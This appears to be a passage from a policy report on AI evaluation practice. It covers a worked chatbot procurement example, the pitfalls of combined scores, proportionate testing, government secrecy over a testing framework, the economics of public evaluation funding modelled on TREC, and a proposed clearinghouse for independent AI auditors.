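The network's guidance does not cover how to build a test, how to interpret results, red teaming, expert assessment, how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, uplift studies or open-world evaluations, and it mostly leaves agents to other documents. The omission of interpretation matters most to buyers, since people can still make careless claims based on a well-run test. The network does warn that automation leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score.

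### What the literature recommends, and where experts disagree

The largest review of recommended practice is part of *Evaluation Cards*. The team registered its plan in advance, found 748 candidate papers and kept 52, published between 2020 and 2025. Two reviewers independently extracted and classified 730 recommendations, with very high agreement (a kappa of about 0.87 to 0.90 for the simpler categories). They sorted them into five stages:

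1. Design: goals, constructs, validity, tasks and ethics.
2. Before the run: scoring rules, withheld questions, pilot tests, baselines and contamination.
3. The run itself: logs, changes along the way and analysis.
4. Later life: access to the data, reuse and maintenance.
5. Publication: results, process and what others need to repeat the work.

The high agreement shows that the reviewers understood the recommendations in the same way, but not that following them improves evaluations. Testing that would require, for example, checking whether benchmarks built this way predict outcomes more accurately. A list of 730 items is also far too long for most evaluators to follow.

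Members of the international network agree on general principles. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, lists eight. Evaluators should state their objective before they start, for example, describe each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The network's discussions left five questions open:

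- whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when money, people and time are short
- how much to publish about methods that could help someone misuse a model
- how flexible a template for reports should be
- how to test whole AI systems and not just models

Individual institutes have since offered answers to three of these questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing systems, Canada's about what to share, and France's about priorities. The question about systems is probably the most important for buyers, who always use a model as part of a larger system.

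### A benefits office chooses a chatbot

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) tries to help with whole systems. An organisation puts together "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. An invented benefits office, which gets 100,000 enquiries a year and has to choose between chatbots X and Y, could use them like this:

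1. Articulate and organise: the office writes down the decision (buy X, buy Y or buy neither) and its objectives. Claimants should get correct answers, people who speak little English should do no worse than they do now, and staff should be able to find and correct mistakes.
2. Define and construct: it decides what counts as evidence. A correct answer, for instance, is one that two experienced advisers both accept.
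3. Apply and measure: it runs the tests.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it compares the results with its objectives and asks what it failed to test.

The office draws on every kind of evidence, though not to the same extent.

| Evidence | What the office does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Makes a shortlist from published scores | X and Y both score well, but not on benefit rules |
| Expert judgement | Advisers grade answers to 400 past enquiries | X: 90% right, 8% wrong, 2% passed to staff. Y: 75% right, 3% wrong, 22% passed to staff |
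| Controlled trial | 900 volunteers fill in a practice claim with X, Y or the existing website and phone line | Large differences between groups |
| Laboratory tests | Changes only the name in an enquiry; tries to extract other people's details | No clear difference |
| Disclosure audit | Asks each company 20 questions about data, testing and security | X answers 8, Y answers 16 |
| Tests of explanations | Changes one fact and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implied | Both fail in about a fifth of cases |
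| Records of use | Tracks complaints and corrected claims | Available only after launch |

It decides not to measure energy. At five messages per enquiry and 0.3 watt-hours per message, the chatbot would use about 150 kilowatt-hours a year, too little to affect the choice.

The trial has 150 people in each combination of group and service. These are the shares who filled in the claim correctly:

| | Existing service | X | Y |
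|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent English speakers | 62% | 80% | 66% |
| People who speak little English | 56% | 40% | 64% |
| Average of the two groups | 59% | 60% | 65% |

On average, X looks slightly better than the existing service. But among people who speak little English, its success rate is 16 points lower, with a 95 percent interval from about 5 to 27 points. Y's 8-point gain in the same group could be due to chance.

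### Why one total score misleads

A manager asks for a single number. The office measures performance by the share of correct answers, transparency by the share of audit questions answered, and social effects by the average from the trial.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 90 | 75 |
| Transparency | 40 | 80 |
| Social effects | 60 | 65 |
| Total with weights of 70, 15 and 15 percent | 78.0 | 74.3 |
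| Total with equal weights | 63.3 | 73.3 |

X wins with the first set of weights and Y with the second. For any weights that add up to 1,

X's lead = 15 × weight of performance − 40 × weight of transparency − 5 × weight of social effects

X leads whenever performance gets more than 60 percent of the weight and transparency and social effects split the rest equally. The office cannot determine by testing whether performance should get that much weight.

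Even equal weights are not fully neutral, because the result also depends on how the scores are scaled. Suppose the office decides that a system with less than 70 percent correct answers is useless, and rescales the range from 70 to 100 to run from 0 to 100. X's performance score becomes 67 and Y's becomes 17. With equal weights, X now wins by 55.6 to 53.9, although neither system has changed.

The total also hides trade-offs. If real enquiries are like the 400 in the test, X will give 8,000 wrong answers a year and pass 2,000 enquiries to staff, while Y will give 3,000 wrong answers and pass on 22,000. Choosing Y therefore means four extra conversations with staff for every wrong answer avoided. The office could judge this trade-off quite well, because it knows what a conversation costs and what can happen to a family that wrongly believes it has no right to help.

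A better method is to set minimum requirements first and then compare the remaining systems on each result separately. X fails the requirement about people who speak little English, and a high score elsewhere can't make up for that. The office could ask X's maker to fix the problem and then repeat the trial, or introduce Y at a few branches and watch the records. A system just below a minimum may be no worse than one just above it, so the office has to consider the margin of error. It should also set the requirements before it sees any results, because otherwise a manager who prefers X can choose the weights that make it win.

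Specialists also still find it difficult to combine evidence. NIST combined the results of its ARIA pilot in "measurement trees", which bring many indicators together step by step. It plans to explore how to weight the indicators and carry their uncertainty through to the final result.

### Is it too early for standards?

NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft does not list tests that every system must pass, and Marks, a risk consultant, thinks this is one of its strengths. He has seen organisations become good at completing assessments without finding out whether they assessed the right risk. According to Marks, the draft cites Goodhart's law as a warning against chasing benchmark scores. Recent history supports this caution, because if a rule had required developers to report SWE-bench Verified scores in 2025, it would have made a faulty benchmark compulsory.

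But flexibility also helps sellers. A company that designs its own assessment can choose objectives that its product already meets, and a buyer can't compare the result with a rival's. Standards bodies could avoid much of this problem by standardising the parts of evaluation that change slowly, such as definitions, which settings to report and how to calculate error margins. They could leave the choice of benchmark to guidance with a sunset clause. The shared reporting formats described earlier would then be a better starting point than a compulsory test.

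Outside critics complain more specifically that AI 800-2 concentrates on what models can do. They want reliability to be an objective from the start, because NIST's own risk management framework treats validity and reliability as the basis for every other quality that makes AI trustworthy. Repeating a benchmark to check consistency requires no new type of evaluation. NIST could fairly reply that one document cannot cover everything and that it plans guidance on other types of evaluation, but that reply is weak on this point. The public may also find it hard to see how NIST deals with such criticism, since NIST does not plan to publish the comments on this draft.

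### How much testing is enough?

The benefits office's trial needs 900 volunteers, which many offices could not afford. The network does not say what evaluators with few resources should do first, but refers them to a 2026 article by Mougan and others in the journal *Science*. According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute recommends that evaluators start by asking who will make the decision and which results would change it, then run light tests and investigate further only where those tests show something.

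This would save the benefits office a lot of work. It has already dropped the energy test because no plausible result would change its choice. It could also try 50 enquiries on each of ten chatbots and give the full set of 400 only to the best two.

Light tests miss rare harms, which is the objection to proportionate testing. If the office tries 30 conversations and sees no serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be almost 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A small budget is a poor reason to accept a large risk to claimants. The amount of testing should therefore depend more on how bad a mistake could be and how easily it could be corrected than on the size of the organisation. Small offices can share the cost. Twenty offices could run the same trial together by recruiting 45 volunteers each, as long as they use the same version of the chatbot with the same instructions.

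### Access and secrecy

Developers sometimes answer demands for scrutiny by letting outsiders use a model, but this may produce little usable evidence. To interpret a low score, an outsider needs to know which version of the model was tested, whether safeguards were on and whether the host had weakened it. In its guidance, the network tells evaluators to record all of these details, but often only the developer or host knows them. In the Google DeepMind pilot of double-blind testing, even a cooperative developer kept some of its code from the evaluator.

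Developers and evaluators have reasons to withhold some things, such as test questions and the details of successful attacks. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, with exceptions for material such as datasets on biological weapons and ways around safeguards. This position is sensible, and it would require disclosing settings, sample sizes and error margins in nearly every case.

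The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). According to Stanciuc (2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), the framework tests models' hacking abilities.

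The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes allegations that the framework could hide manipulation and corruption. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information).

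The government has good reason to hide the actual hacking tasks, but much less reason to hide the metrics. It could keep the tasks secret, as NIST does in its programme with hidden test sets, and still publish what its framework measures, who does the testing and what happens after a bad result. Without that information, outsiders cannot check whether the tests are valid or whether officials treat all companies alike, so the allegations are hard to confirm or dismiss.

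## What public research funding can do for evaluation

Developers pay for much of the evaluation of their own models, and they can afford good staff and plenty of computing power. The case for public funding rests mainly on the kinds of evidence that developers have little reason to pay for and universities often cannot afford.

### Evaluation as a public good

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its maker cannot easily stop anyone from using. A published method for measuring whether tutoring systems help pupils would be a public good. Suppose the method costs $1 million to develop and saves 30 organisations $100,000 each. The total benefit is $3 million, but no organisation gains enough to pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to pay.

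A withheld test set is less clearly a public good, because its owner can charge for each run. Fees could cover its cost, but they would keep out small developers and university researchers, even though one more run costs the owner very little. The case for public funding is stronger for definitions, methods and published results, which anyone can copy for free.

Developers also have little reason to fund measurements that may make them look bad. A company that pays for a long study of whether pupils learn less with its tutoring system risks bad publicity. Developers do sometimes take such risks, as OpenAI did when it exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified. But a developer uses coding benchmark scores to improve its products, so it needs to know whether the benchmark works, and it has no such need for a study of what data workers earn.

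### What each kind of evidence costs

The table combines published figures from studies described earlier. The estimate for expert grading assumes that four researchers spend ten minutes on each of 135 proposals, roughly as in *TASTE*, and earn the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first trial.

| Evidence | Published basis | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running a benchmark suite on 30 models | HELM in 2022: $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours of computing | $78,000, at an assumed $2 per hour of computing |
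| Expert grading | 90 hours of work | $13,500 |
| Building a biology benchmark | Two benchmarks | $0.4 million and $2.9 million |
| Randomised laboratory trial | 153 participants | $1.9 million |
| The same trial, large enough to detect a doubling of success | About 640 participants | $8 million, at the same cost per person |

The grading estimate leaves out the cost of recruiting the experts and writing the rubric, so the real cost would be higher. The trial still cost far more than either of the first two kinds of evidence, and the difference grows with every new model because rerunning a benchmark costs only a few thousand dollars. Evaluators with small budgets will therefore keep producing benchmark scores, even when a decision depends on what people can do with the model.

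### The return on an earlier programme

Research on search engines provides some of the best evidence that public funding of evaluation can be worthwhile. Around 1990, researchers tested search methods on collections of at most about 12,000 documents and had no common way to measure success, so they could not easily compare results or tell whether a method would work on a much larger collection. In 1992 NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), building on work for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its first collection had about 750,000 documents, with queries and judgements of which documents were relevant to each query. Every year, research groups tested their systems on the same material, then met to discuss what had worked and what had failed.

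NIST later commissioned a study of the programme's economic value, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*. Nobody buys or sells what TREC provides, so the team surveyed researchers about its value to their organisations, using a method called a bidding game:

1. The survey calculated a starting value from the size of the research team and the number of years it had used TREC.
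2. It asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much.
3. After a yes it proposed a higher value, and after a no a lower one, until the answer changed.
4. The team scaled up the results to the whole country, using figures on research spending.

The starting value was

(annual fee + number of researchers × $146,000 × 50%) × years of use

The fee was $200,000 for companies and $20,000 for universities, based on what an existing supplier of language data charged its members. The $146,000 was the estimated annual cost of one researcher. A company with ten researchers and five years of use would first see a value of about $4.7 million, which included 50 percent of its researcher costs. If the company answered yes, that share rose to 70 percent and the value to $6.1 million. If it answered no, the share fell to 25 percent and the value to $2.8 million.

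From 1991 to 2009, TREC cost NIST and its partners $29 million in 2009 prices, or about $1.5 million a year. Participants spent another $1 million on fees and travel. Surveyed organisations reported benefits of $105 million, which became $153 million after scaling up. With future sums discounted by 7 percent a year, the benefits were 3.35 times the costs using the reported figures and 5.07 times using the scaled-up ones.

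These ratios are less precise than they look. The team recruited people partly through TREC's mailing list, and 83 percent of the 93 American respondents had attended its workshops. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that many respondents probably took part because they had benefited, and that the starting value in a bidding game can influence the final answer. Companies accounted for 86 percent of the reported benefits, but only 28 respondents worked for one. The annual benefit reported by companies rose from $3.3 million in 1997 to $8.6 million in 1998, which suggests that a few large answers had a big effect on the total.

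The study also assumed that nobody else would have created a similar programme, though it acknowledges that another government agency might eventually have created one. Two thirds of the reported benefits date from 2000 or later, when such a programme could have been providing some of them.

On the other hand, the ratios leave out the benefits to people who use search engines. Rowe and colleagues estimated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching the web between 1999 and 2009, but considered the figure too subjective to convert into money. The programme would have lost money only if its true benefits were less than 30 percent of those reported, so it probably paid for itself, although the exact ratio is unreliable.

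### What TREC can show about AI

TREC shows that a shared test can be cheap and useful in a field that lacks one. NIST emphasises that TREC reached far more people than took part in it. In the survey, 71 percent of respondents had used TREC's evaluation methods on other data, and 47 percent had used its collections for tasks that TREC never studied.

Unlike search researchers in 1992, AI developers today can build large tests themselves and hold far more usage data than any public body. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told the team that TREC's influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies. A public programme for AI may become outdated much sooner than TREC did.

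The study also measured benefits to people who wanted the tests. AI developers in a similar survey might put a low value on a test that reveals discrimination, even if the public would value it highly. The average return on $29 million also does not show what the next $29 million would earn, particularly in a field that already has thousands of benchmarks.

### Current public money

Budgets for AI evaluation are hard to compare, because governments often include it in wider programmes. The amounts below also have different legal status.

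| Programme | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratories, all subjects | $843.9 million | Enacted for 2026 |
| The same laboratories | $729.2 million | Requested for 2027; the House draft has $725.4 million |
| AI research and measurement at NIST | $55 million, including $10 million for CAISI | Enacted for 2026 |
| Additional AI work at NIST, including CAISI | $17 million | Requested for 2027 |
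| US National Science Foundation, all subjects | $8.75 billion | Enacted for 2026; about $4 billion requested for 2027 |
| UK grants for systemic AI safety | £8.5 million | Announced in May 2024 |
| EU testing and experimentation facilities | Over €220 million for about five years | Launched in 2023, with money from the EU, member states and partners |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Announced in 2024 |

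The laboratory figures and the $17 million come from NIST (2026). The administration wants to spend more on AI while cutting NIST's laboratories by about 14 percent overall, which could weaken the measurement research that AI evaluation draws on.

A budget request is a poor guide to what an agency will receive. The administration asked for $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2026, and Congress provided more than twice as much, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. An appropriation also doesn't show what an agency has spent. Szakal (2026) reports that NIST's spending plan was still under review in the executive branch in March 2026, five months into the financial year. None of the sums in the table is a record of money spent on evaluation.

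Plans and bills provide even less certainty. The 2023 US plan for AI research and development includes measurement and evaluation among its nine strategies but provides no money. A 2026 bill by Senators Young and Cantwell would establish AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools if Congress passes it.

The UK AI Security Institute set up its grants with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The first round offered up to £200,000 per project, roughly a seventh of the cost of the laboratory trial. The EU's facilities let companies test products in realistic settings in farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. Such testing helps with external validity, but the facilities are more a service for testing particular products than research on how to measure. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, can fund such research, but its budget of more than €90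 billion for 2021 to 2027 covers every field of science.

The $10 million for CAISI would pay for five trials like the laboratory trial, or one large enough to detect a doubling, with little left for anything else.

### Objections to public funding

Governments struggle to match what developers pay, so the best evaluators may not want to work for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could recruit from the same pool as industry. This might ease the shortage of evaluators if Congress provides enough money for salaries.

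Public funding is also slow to arrive. In Szakal's timeline, NIST prepares its 2028 request during the 2026 financial year, so a new idea may wait more than a year for funding. Many benchmarks are saturated by then. The delay is a good reason not to fund individual benchmarks through annual budgets, but it matters less for work that stays useful for longer, such as a statistical method or a study that follows pupils for five years.

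Political influence is a more serious danger. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises it for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. The article proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessing, since they don't depend on developers' money. However, because these centres rely on government contracts, they would be more exposed to pressure from officials than from developers.

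Politics can also affect which evaluators people see as neutral. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some independent evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. A government could respond by funding only evaluators it likes. Independent panels that choose projects by published criteria and funding from several countries would both make this harder.

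A well-funded official test may also become the target that every developer trains for. TREC's separate "tracks", each for a different kind of search, suggest a way to limit this. Of the people who used the web search track, 74 percent found it very important for their research, compared with 16 percent for the spam track. Funders can't easily predict which tests will be useful, so it makes sense to start several small ones, withhold some of their data and close the tests that stop working.

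### Which instrument fills which gap

| Instrument | Gap it could fill | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for measurement theory | Contested constructs, such as fairness or productivity | Working evaluators may ignore the results |
| Maintained, withheld test sets | Leaked questions and faults that nobody repairs | Costs continue for as long as the test is in use |
| Computing and model access | University researchers cannot run the largest models or study closed ones | Money alone does not open a closed model |
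| Long-term panels and trials | Effects on learning, health or work that take years | Results may describe obsolete models |
| Replication | Most scores come from only one organisation | Brings researchers little prestige |
| Training | A shortage of qualified evaluators | Developers may hire the people trained |
| Prizes | Specific faults that anyone can verify | Unsuitable where people disagree about success |
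| Accreditation | Buyers cannot tell good evaluators from bad ones | May give poor tests official approval |

Panels and trials perhaps most deserve public funding, because they are expensive and developers have the least reason to fund them. A panel that follows the same people for years can remain useful as models change, provided it records which systems they used. Computing power is a lower priority where the main obstacle is permission, because a grant cannot make a company reveal its training data.

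NIST already maintains withheld test sets through its AI Technology Evaluation. Such programmes need a steady budget more than a large one, because someone has to fix and replace questions every year.

Prizes could be a very cheap way to do some jobs, such as finding flawed test questions. OpenAI's engineers found serious flaws in about 82 problems in SWE-bench Verified. At $500 for each confirmed flaw, a public competition would have paid about $41,000 for the same discoveries. This works only where outsiders can read the questions, so a test with private questions needs paid reviewers instead.

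Training experts takes longer to help. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, describes a substantial shortage of experts and calls for more investment in subjects such as applied statistics. Some of the people trained will go to work for developers, but the loss is only partial if they improve evaluation there.

With $10 million a year, an agency could pay for one trial of 153 people ($1.9 million), a programme the size of TREC (perhaps $2.3 million at today's prices) and 100 expert-graded studies ($1.35 million). That would leave about $4.4 million for theory, replication and training. The agency would probably learn more from this mix than from spending nearly all the money on one large trial, unless an urgent decision depended on that trial.

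### The clearinghouse proposal

Public money can also change who chooses the evaluator. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors' work. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient with the company.

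Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to stand between the two. It makes four recommendations:

1. The government creates the clearinghouse, which oversees firms that audit AI.
2. Auditors have to meet minimum standards to receive accreditation.
3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the audits and help new auditing firms to enter the market.
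4. The clearinghouse assigns an auditor to each audit.

Developers would therefore still pay for evaluations, but they would no longer choose who carries them out. The proposal is modelled on the rules for company accounts but goes further. In the US, an oversight board supervises the auditors of listed companies, but each company still selects and pays its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* describes suggestions for a similar board for AI, which would leave that conflict in place.

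There is good evidence from pollution auditing that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their readings. The auditors then reported far fewer polluting factories as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the results do not show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Checking the auditors' readings was also easier than checking AI evaluations would be, since an inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit.

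The opt-in fee is probably the weakest part of the plan. Developers that expect bad results can stay out, and every departure raises the cost for the rest. If six companies shared costs of $30 million a year, each would pay $5 million, but if two left, the other four would each pay $7.5 million. The clearinghouse might then soften its audits to keep the remaining companies, which would move the conflict of interest from the auditor to the clearinghouse. Making audits a condition of government contracts would give companies a reason to stay. Compulsory fees would be safer still but would need more political support.

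Neutral assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. If only three firms can test a model for biological risks, and two have recently worked for its developer, the clearinghouse has only one firm left to assign. Assigning audits at random could send a privacy expert to examine hacking abilities, so it would be better to choose at random among firms with the right skills.

The proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions expose federal agencies to more partisan influence. It would therefore have the government oversee private auditors instead of doing the testing itself. But officials who control accreditation and assignments could still favour certain firms. Publishing the criteria, the assignments and the reasons for any exceptions would at least make favouritism easier to detect.

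Accreditation may also come before the science is ready. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. An accredited auditor could competently run a test with poor construct validity, and the developer could then use the result in court as proof that it had been careful. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns more generally that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Early accreditation should therefore cover things an examiner can check, such as independence, record-keeping and statistical competence, and leave out any promise that a model is safe.

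At least one developer also supports some kind of pooled funding. According to fathomai, in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic's policy framework calls for it, along with safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Fathom campaigns for independent verification, and Desai (2026), who asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors, runs a firm that sells AI audits, so both have an interest in the outcome.

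Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a fund with an independent manager and clear rules on who qualifies as an assessor. Such a fund might be quicker to set up than a federal body and less exposed to changes of government, but it would have less power to make developers cooperate. Public money could make either arrangement more independent by covering its fixed costs, so it could survive losing a large developer's fees.
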